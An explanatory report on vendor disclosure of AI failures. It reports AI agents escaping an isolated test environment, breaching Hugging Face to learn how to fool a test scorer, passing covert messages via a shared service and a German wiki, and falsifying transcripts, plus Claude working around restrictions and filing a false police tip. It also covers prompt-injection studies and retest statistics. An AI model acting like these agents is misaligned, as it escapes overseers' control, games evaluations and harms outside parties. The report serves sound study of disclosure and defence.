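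Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate in the second batch came from changes to the model, changes in policy or chance. By a standard statistical test, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed, so the drop is weak evidence of an improvement. X and xAI did not answer questions about what they had changed between the two batches, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

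The public announcement was at least partly true, since Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many of the images. The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. xAI therefore can't easily argue that refusing these requests was beyond current technology.

Reuters needed only a few dozen prompts to show that the limits didn't cover everything Grok could do, because one success disproves a claim that something can't happen. Failed prompts are harder to interpret. Grok failed to produce the requested images 24 times across the two batches, but it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave a generic error or no response, or produced pictures of different people. A tester who counted all 24 as refusals would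 have credited xAI with a safeguard that may not have been operating.

### What a clean retest shows

If a tester repeats an attack *n* times after a fix and it never works, the real success rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that the tester missed it. Statisticians work out how high the rate could be before *n* failed attempts in a row would be surprising.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

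(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If 100 attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%.

Attackers can usually try more than once, so the last column below shows how likely an attacker would be to succeed at least once in 50 attempts if the true rate were at the upper bound.

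| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1% |

(For 10 attempts, 3/*n* would give 30%, which is a little too high because the shortcut works only for small *p*.)

These are the worst cases consistent with the test results, and the real rate may be much lower. But a vendor that announces a fix after ten clean attempts has very little basis for telling customers the attack no longer works. After the Copilot email bug, Microsoft gave customers no count of tests.

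The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the tester sends the same message 100 times, the result applies only to that message. For the missing permission check in the invented office assistant, asking the clerk's question 100 times would reveal almost nothing more than asking it once, because ordinary code generally does the same thing each time. The vendor learned more by trying 2,000 other requests, which puts the bound at 0.15% if they are a fair sample of what employees ask. Testing such a sample is sensible because the employees aren't trying to defeat the rule.

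### Attackers who adapt

When a message fails, an attacker studies the response and writes a better one, so the attempts are neither independent nor similar to those in the vendor's test. Several experiments from 2026 show that this makes a large difference.

The closest match to the example of 100 clean attempts comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) created 100 scenarios in which an AI model uses software tools for a user and comes across text that an attacker has planted. The attacker was an AI system of 16 cooperating agents that revised their attempts as they went. The attack succeeded if it got the model to take a specific action unrelated to the user's request.

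The researchers tested the attack in 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, and allowed up to 150 attempts in each. The attack never succeeded when any of three weaker Gemini models ran it, although a further analysis of one of these attackers found a success rate of about 1%. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the attack, it succeeded in 13 scenarios, and in 34 when the limit rose to 320 attempts.

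A tester who had only the weaker attackers would have seen no successes in 100 scenarios and calculated an upper bound of 3%. That bound would have been correct for those attackers, but the stronger attacker's success rate was four times as high within the same number of attempts and eleven times as high with more. A clean result can therefore go out of date when attackers get access to a better model, even if the product hasn't changed.

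In some ways, the experiment was harder on the models than real use would be. Google turned off the safeguards that normally surround its models, and the actions the attacker wanted were harmless. A model might be quicker to resist an instruction to send away someone's passwords. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to measure whether a model can stick to its user's instructions, not just whether it recognises danger.

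*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test directly. The researchers collected prompt injections that a working browser agent had encountered on real websites and tried them against seven AI models on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. An automated attacker then revised each injection in response to the model's behaviour, in up to 64 attempts, which raised the success rates to between 31% and 95%.

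| Model | Original injections | Revised injections | Revised injections that had to change something, such as a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

On the original injections alone, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked nearly equal, and both looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5. After the injections were revised, Claude Sonnet 5 was by far the most resistant of the three. A vendor that retests only the reported attack can therefore get a figure that doesn't even rank products correctly. These models were not the newest when the study came out in October, and newer ones may do better.

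Human attackers have produced similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. On a selected set of the attacks, a single attempt at each forbidden behaviour succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models.

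Models have improved since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks replayed from this competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but Chen and colleagues found this kind of test to be misleading.

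None of these experiments tested a particular vendor's fix, but they show why the 20% in the Bayesian example, the share of incomplete fixes that could still support a convincing account, depends heavily on how the vendor tested. Most incomplete fixes would pass a retest that only replayed the reported attack, so the account would be little more informative than the word "fixed". Far fewer would pass if a capable attacker had spent days trying to get past them. A vendor that wants customers to give its retest much weight has to tell them who or what attacked the fix, how many attempts the attacker had and whether it could adapt.

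### Whether anyone can remove prompt injection completely

OpenAI and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre both doubt that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely, but their advice differs somewhat.

In the December 2025 post on its Atlas browser, OpenAI said that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging", meaning it can't promise that an attack will fail every time. It hopes to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly by finding them before outsiders do. To find them, it used an automated attacker that learned by trial and error and could see the browser agent's private reasoning, which real attackers can't. The automated attacker found methods that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent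 to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks, which is more demanding than replaying a reported one. But its post gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so a customer can't tell how much safer the browser became.

David C puts more weight on what happens when an attack succeeds. He wants organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after every reasonable precaution. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he suggests it may not be a good use for a language model. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how they reduce it. By that standard, customers should be slightly more suspicious of a vendor that calls a prompt injection flaw "fixed" without qualification.

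The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this caution. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is "quite far from solved", despite the low scores on older tests, and that vendors should not rely on model training alone. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models protected in nine different ways. It eventually broke every defence that depended on the model protecting itself. Only a filter in ordinary code held. It checked each response before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

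An adaptive attacker failed in all 15,000 attempts, which puts the success rate below 0.02% by the 3/*n* rule. The result is still narrower than it looks, because the filter only had to recognise certain secrets in the model's output, which is fairly simple. A harmful email is harder for a filter to recognise, because the user might have wanted to send it.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a broader kind of protection, a system called Progent that limits an agent's actions from outside the model. Attacks designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more often than standard attacks, which succeeded 4.2% of the time. The researchers warn that the low figure may reflect "a weak attack as much as a strong defense". Vendors rarely include such a warning with their own retests, though it would often apply.

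If the Bayesian example assumed that only 5% of prompt injection fixes were complete, the word "fixed" would leave the estimated chance of a complete fix at about 5%, and even the detailed account would raise it to only 19%. A customer would learn more by asking how often a capable attacker still succeeds and what the agent can do once hijacked. A 2% success rate may be acceptable if the agent can only read public web pages, but probably not if it can read the payroll folder and send email. In that case, the customer would do better to remove one of those abilities than to wait for a fix.

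## What do fuller accounts reveal that first statements did not?

Few customers can retest a product as Radware and Reuters did, so most depend on what the vendor publishes. Sometimes a company issues a short statement about a failure and a much longer one later. Comparing the two can show what short statements tend to omit.

The best-documented case began with an incident rather than an announced fix. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents on ExploitGym, which tests how well AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

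### Seven accounts in six weeks

The first account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July, before anyone knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) identified them as its own on 21 July. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, which Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The next day, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement. Two OpenAI employees spoke at the Black Hat conference on 5 August, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) compiles the dates from a video of their talk.

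On 26 August OpenAI published its full technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, three researchers working for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, published separate findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| Account | What became known | What an outsider would still have got wrong |
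|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | An AI system had broken in, read some internal datasets and taken credentials. Hugging Face had closed the way in. | That a hostile attacker was behind it |
| OpenAI, 21 July | The intruders were OpenAI's own models, trying to cheat on a test. | That OpenAI had caught them in the act |
| Hugging Face, 27 July (in Schneier) | The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets. | That the agents mainly wanted the answers to the test |
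| OpenAI, 28 July | One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents had also used four accounts on four other services. | That the trouble began in July |
| OpenAI, 5 August (in Willison) | The trouble began in May, and a repair in early July had not held. | That OpenAI's staff first noticed it in July |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Staff had seen warning signs in late May and again on 27 June. | That OpenAI knew of no other incident outsiders would want to hear about |
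| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. | That the investigators had checked OpenAI's account of its own controls |

Hugging Face said it did not know which model had attacked it. It guessed that someone was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one, and most readers would have pictured a criminal. OpenAI evidently did not know either, since on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

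In its 21 July statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of activity on OpenAI's own systems, which an alert flagged on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its break-in, which was how the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

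The bullet points of 28 July could also mislead. OpenAI wrote that no models planned for upcoming release had been involved, but one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. OpenAI also wrote that it had deactivated the research prototype. According to the August report, it found another saved version from the same family of models and shut it down on 29 July. The statement may have been accurate about the prototype, but a reader would probably have assumed that related versions had been deactivated too.

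In July, both companies thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did it mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

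What the agents want affects what a company should repair. Hiding answers would help against agents that want them, but not against agents that already have them and want to tamper with the marking. OpenAI explained the worry about the scorer in its shorter post of 26 August, but in the technical report it published that day, it still described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

Detailed accounts can also contain smaller errors. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noticed that Hugging Face had revised its timeline on 29 July to make clear that the agents had used an unprotected program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running there, and had not compromised Modal itself.

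### A repair that did not hold

The August report is most useful on OpenAI's controls because it explains how one repair failed. OpenAI had intended most of the agents to work separately and many to have no internet access, but all of them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. During May, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages through this service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both at around that time, but the leaders who would handle the incident in July did not know about the messages or what they meant.

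A second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test and using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the service and took it down. Responders investigating the outage found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, which later turned out to be the agents' work. On 5 and 6 July the responders rebuilt the service, removed the shared credentials the agents had exploited and blocked the route that had given the agents control. The rebuild erased the messages as a side effect.

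OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board. On 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

As far as the report shows, the responders closed the route they knew about but did not yet understand the wider problem, which was that supposedly isolated agents could use a shared service to reach both the outside world and each other. The agents' next way out used different flaws but depended on the same arrangement, so it can reasonably be called a variant. There was also an organisational cause, as one group of employees had seen disallowed internet access in May, another had dealt with the alert in June, and the people leading the July repair did not have all the information.

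OpenAI's timeline also lists three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, all of which failed. By the calculation for clean retests, three failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%. The agents were also free to try other methods.

OpenAI made this repair internally and did not announce it, so it is not an example of a misleading claim. But if someone had asked the responders on 7 July whether they had fixed the flaw, they could have honestly said yes. Outsiders hardly ever get a single document that describes such a repair, why it fell short and what happened next.

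In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early warning signs it had missed "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter post, it wrote that they "should have", which admits an error. Both accounts are much more informative than the talk on 5 August. After that talk, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut down the operation in early July. At that point, an attentive journalist could still believe that the company had acted as soon as it noticed.

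### What the outside investigators could check

The three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. OpenAI gave access to one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, even though he had publicly posted a 13-point list of questions about the incident in July.

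OpenAI had originally planned to give the researchers two days, but it invited them back twice, once to clarify how it had compiled the data and once to provide more complete transcripts. The researchers took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which they needed because there was too much text to read unaided. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so figures such as the 700 attackers are best treated as estimates.

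OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers reviewed came from 7 July or later. The investigation excluded the earlier training runs, the break-in at OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

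Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They said these concerns had influenced some of their judgments in drafting and editing, but that they stood by their substantive claims.

Critics thought OpenAI restricted the investigators too much. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, as saying the investigators' access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

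That description of the result seems too strong. The researchers corrected the accepted explanation of why the agents attacked, and published details that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, such as agents learning to falsify parts of their own transcripts. But the criticism is fair about the controls. Nobody outside OpenAI checked the company's claims about what its staff knew in May, why they let the test continue in June or whether the new safeguards work.

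### OpenAI's two explanations of a flattering chatbot

OpenAI had also published a fuller second account of an earlier problem, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, posted on 29 April, OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term user feedback. A reader could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had made a training mistake nobody could have spotted before the public tried the model.

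*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May, gave a different account. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed this had weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update anyway because the standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, a decision it now described as "the wrong call".

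In its second account, OpenAI attributed much of the failure to the decision to release the update rather than to the training. Adjusting the feedback signal would therefore not be enough, because if the review before release had also failed, the next update might go wrong in an entirely different way. OpenAI accepted this and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the other measurements looked good. On the six-level scale, the first post reached level 4 and the second reached level 5, even though OpenAI was still unsure exactly how its changes had combined.

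In both cases, the first statement left out that people inside the company had noticed something wrong beforehand. Two cases from one company don't establish a rule, and the people who wrote the July 2026 statement may not have known about the warnings. But an ignored warning is usually both the most embarrassing part of an account and the most useful part for customers judging whether the same thing will happen again.

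The circumstances of the two incidents were otherwise very different. Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could see the flattery, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence, and it expanded on its first explanation three days later. The fuller account of the Hugging Face incident took five weeks, which is understandable given how much evidence investigators had to read.

### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

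Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in the weeks after the attack, both saying their models had hacked real systems during testing.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is a fairly convincing fix for the evaluations because it doesn't depend on the model behaving better, but it doesn't obviously cover the unintended actions Claude took during ordinary internal use.

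In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such small cases, which it could easily have left out. But a thorough report in October was little use to detectives who might have acted on a false tip in July. They needed a phone call then, even without any explanation about Claude. The police complained about slow detection as well as slow reporting, and Anthropic couldn't have warned them about something it hadn't noticed. OpenAI was also slow to detect a problem. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but the attack had ended a week earlier.

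### Why these companies disclosed more

The most obvious reason for OpenAI's openness is that the victim was able to investigate. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, recovered logs of what the agents had done and published its first notice before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. By the time OpenAI made a statement, it could not have kept the incident secret for long. OpenAI had said nothing publicly about the message board in May, the alert in June or the outage in July, none of which involved a victim in a position to speak up.

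A less well-equipped victim received much less information. Nolan writes that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as another message board for about two months. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but OpenAI confirmed the incident only in September, after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the activity.

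Good records also helped. Microsoft had lacked them in the Exchange Online case, but OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' actions and reasoning, and Hugging Face could match those actions with its own logs. Without those records, the report would have been much less detailed, even with a sincere promise of full disclosure.

The effect of press and public pressure is harder to measure. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised more details. Three days later, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, wanted a far fuller account. OpenAI committed to a public technical report the same day. The pressure probably made the promise more specific, but OpenAI may have planned such a report anyway.

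OpenAI published the missed warnings despite considerable legal risk. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the week the report came out. According to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the attack. The disclosure shows that a company facing legal action can still explain a control failure, though OpenAI may have expected investigators to find the same facts eventually.

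Companies rarely publish as much about their own failures as OpenAI did in this report, and outside pressure can't explain everything it disclosed. OpenAI disclosed that a team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, which no outsider was likely to find out soon. It also disclosed that agents had obtained administrator access to part of its cloud systems, read 956 stored secrets there, and downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

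### What a company cannot settle about itself

A company that writes its own account chooses what it covers. The technical report of 26 August describes the route to Hugging Face and an unrelated episode in May when agents used strangers' Hugging Face accounts, but it doesn't mention the German wiki. OpenAI later explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. A misused wiki looks minor as a security issue, but it matters much more to someone asking whether OpenAI can keep its agents within their limits.

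OpenAI blamed the gap on the lack of agreed rules. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. That is reasonable for borderline cases, but less persuasive as a reason for not mentioning the wiki in late August, when OpenAI was already publishing a long report on agents that had used unauthorised message boards. If its employees' account to Reuters is right, some of them already knew about the wiki by then.

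Readers also can't check what people inside the company knew or why they acted. OpenAI's report records that the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, but it doesn't explain why they did so or why the May sighting never reached the people who needed it. The company said it was still reviewing how it handles such warnings. The explanation may be innocent, for example that a team regarded the messages as a curiosity, but only someone with access to the staff and their correspondence could confirm it. Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents.

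Claims about what would have happened with better controls have the same problem. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring methods, an advantage the monitors would not have had in July. Their performance on an incident nobody has studied yet would be better evidence.

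OpenAI has described extensive repairs, including stricter isolation, less internet access and a rule that responders should pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. Several of these repairs address causes that the July repair missed. But OpenAI had also tested and validated the environment that the agents escaped from, so its assurance about the new one is weak evidence until outsiders test it.

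## Who needs the missing information, and what for?

How much an omission matters depends on what the reader has to decide. A customer may need to decide right away whether to replace passwords, while another vendor wants to know whether its own product has the same flaw. Auditors, insurers and researchers make other decisions and need different details.

### Customers deciding what to do next

A firm that hears about a repaired flaw needs to know whether the flaw affected it, whether to replace any passwords or access keys, and whether it has to notify anyone. To work this out, it needs dates, versions, settings and the kind of data involved. Suppose a team keeps 40 keys on machines that run Claude Code. It can leave all 40 alone if it can show that it never ran a vulnerable version, but if it can't tell, the safe choice is to replace them all.

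The duty to notify can arise long after the vulnerability is fixed. In a post for Pistachio about gaps in Copilot's audit log, Korman points out that lawyers use such logs as evidence, so a company that had given a court its log for July 2025 might have had to correct the record.

A detailed account can help customers even when the best evidence is missing. While Copilot Studio was failing to log some changes, someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off the recording of its conversations and then extracted company data as an anonymous visitor. The log would have shown none of those changes. Datadog published the dates of the gap and searches that customers could run on other logs to find who had used Copilot Studio in that period. The searches can't show what each person changed, but they give a security team a short list of people to ask.

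Vendors also benefit when customers know what a failure looks like, because they can then report it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest.

### Vendors with similar products

Other vendors need to know which features of a design made the flaw possible. Guan found a weakness in three coding agents, which combined strangers' text with secret keys and powerful tools. According to SecurityWeek, he thinks the same weakness probably exists in agents that handle workplace chat, support tickets or email. A company that makes an email agent can compare its design with that description without seeing the attack. An advisory that mentioned only "prompt injection" would be much less useful, because nearly every agent is vulnerable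 to it to some degree.

Other vendors also need to know what the repair was, so that they don't copy a weak one. According to Guan, Google added protective wording to its agent's instructions, and Anthropic stopped its agent from using one tool. He argues that neither company fixed the underlying problem, which was that the agents had access to more tools than they needed. He thinks the attack still works in principle, but this is an expert judgement, because he did not try to get past Anthropic's change. Another vendor could still take that judgement into account, which it could not have done from the companies' own public statements.

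### Auditors and insurers

An auditor has to decide whether a vendor's control works, and a single successful test is weak evidence that it does. An auditor who approved Copilot Studio's logging in October 2025, when Datadog found it repaired, would have been wrong within a month. To do better, the auditor would need the results of repeated tests and a list of the changes Microsoft made between them.

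An insurer has to estimate how often a control will fail and how many of its clients would claim at once. Suppose it covers 100 firms that use the same AI assistant, and each has a 1% chance per year of a leak that costs $1 million. The expected cost is $1 million a year, whether or not the leaks are related. If the leaks come from mistakes in the firms' own settings, they are mostly independent, and more than five firms would claim in fewer than one year in a thousand. If they come from a flaw in the vendor's shared servers, all 100 firms could claim together, which would cost $100 million about once a century. The insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second case, but a notice that an issue is "resolved" doesn't help the insurer decide which case applies.

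### Finding the cause of an agent's mistake

Most of these readers need some account of the cause, which is especially hard to give for an AI agent because several things may have gone wrong together. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for investigating such incidents, based on methods used in fields such as aviation. It divides the possible causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and methods, its system prompt and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to users and tools.
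- **Contextual factors** come from the situation in which the agent was working. The task may have been unclear, a tool may have been unavailable or had too many privileges, or a web page may have contained a prompt injection.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in how the agent carried out the task. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen a bad course of action or carried out a good one badly. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

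Ezell and colleagues match these causes to three kinds of evidence. Activity logs record what the agent received, what it did and any reasoning it wrote down, and can help identify all three groups of causes. System documentation, such as a list of recent changes, mainly helps identify system factors, but access to the system itself lets investigators rerun the incident and examine the other causes. Information about tools, including their permissions and error messages, helps identify contextual factors. Without logs or a rerun, investigators have almost no way to identify a cognitive error. Logs are still limited evidence, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

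A hypothetical case illustrates why this evidence matters. A firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier's bank account in the firm's database and sends the money. A thief emails an invoice with instructions to use a new account, and the agent sends $18,000 there. The vendor later announces that it has "resolved an issue that could cause incorrect payments in limited circumstances".

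| Possible cause | Type | Evidence that would reveal it | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update stopped a filter from scanning emails | System | List of recent changes, the filter's own log | Restore the filter and test it after every update |
| Training had rewarded the agent for finishing payments without asking questions | System | Training records, tests of an earlier version | Retrain the model |
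| The database was unavailable, so the agent relied on the email | Contextual | The database's error messages | Block payments while the database is down |
| The agent had both account numbers but overlooked the difference | Cognitive | Activity log | Have ordinary code compare the numbers |
| The agent registered the difference but treated the email as more up to date | Cognitive | Activity log, including written reasoning | Require a person to approve any new account |

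The vendor's statement is consistent with all five causes, and several could be true at once. If the vendor added that the cause was a prompt injection, the firm would learn that the email mattered, which it probably knew already. It still could not tell whether a filter had failed or whether its own unreliable database had contributed to the theft. If the database had contributed, the firm would need to fix it.

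Ezell and colleagues found similar gaps in a real case, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's scaffolding had neither caught the malicious email nor blocked the harmful output, but not how Microsoft had designed the scaffolding. They also couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or had recognised that it wasn't one and complied anyway. They concluded that an investigator would need detailed logs, the model's reasoning and a record of changes to Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate.

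The framework has no separate category for organisational causes, such as the failure to get warnings to the right people at OpenAI. Sidhu and colleagues partly fill this gap by proposing that investigators examine records of design changes made after release, documented safeguards, and how staff approve decisions or pass on concerns.

### What incident databases record

Researchers often study AI failures through public databases, which contain little of this evidence. The OECD runs one of the largest. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor collects news stories and uses language models to sort them into incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Another model then writes a title, a summary and other details from three of the articles. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles.

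If a vendor didn't tell reporters what caused a failure, the OECD's monitor is unlikely to include the cause. *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* gives the cause only as "a bug". It also states that the bug led to privacy breaches, although Microsoft had said that nobody saw anything they weren't already allowed to see. A fuller explanation published later might not correct the entry, because the monitor normally writes its summary when it first adds an event and collects articles for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. OpenAI's full report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, came out five weeks after its first statement.

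The OECD monitor's entry on Claude Code, *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data*, credits Guan with discovering both sandbox flaws, whereas SecurityWeek credits someone else with the first. The entry also classifies the case as an incident while acknowledging that nobody had confirmed an attack. The entry on the audit log, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), is also classified as an incident, though it notes that the coverage describes no specific harm. By the OECD's own definitions, both cases look more like hazards.

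The audit log entry lists six press items, two with the same headline, and all six probably go back to Korman's post. A researcher who treated them as six independent confirmations would be misled. *Report 6238* (2025) in the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, is a copy of that post. The copy makes the source clearer, but both databases depend on one outsider who happened to notice the flaw and decided to write about it.

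Some entries would also distort a count. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot and xAI Grok AI Incidents* (2026) combines two unrelated cases at different companies, a security flaw in Copilot and Grok's sexualised images, so they would be counted as one. The title of OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) suggests stolen data, but its summary describes flaws that a security firm found in Microsoft and Salesforce products, so a discovery could be counted as an attack.

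Better software could fix many of these mistakes, but it couldn't supply a cause the vendor never disclosed. Researchers need the cause even to count failures properly. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or several. Radware's two attacks on ChatGPT, for example, may have exploited two flaws or one flaw that OpenAI had only partly repaired, and researchers can't tell which without knowing what OpenAI changed.

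### Why the number of published flaws is a poor measure of safety

Suppose vendor A found ten flaws in its product last year and published all ten, while vendor B found twenty and published two. Someone who counted advisories would conclude that A's product had five times as many flaws as B's, even though B had found twice as many.

The trend in published totals can be just as misleading. If B finds twelve flaws this year and publishes all of them, its published total rises from two to twelve even though it found 40% fewer flaws than last year. Something like this may have happened at Microsoft, which began publishing CVEs for critical cloud flaws in 2024. The new policy would have increased its total even if its products hadn't changed.

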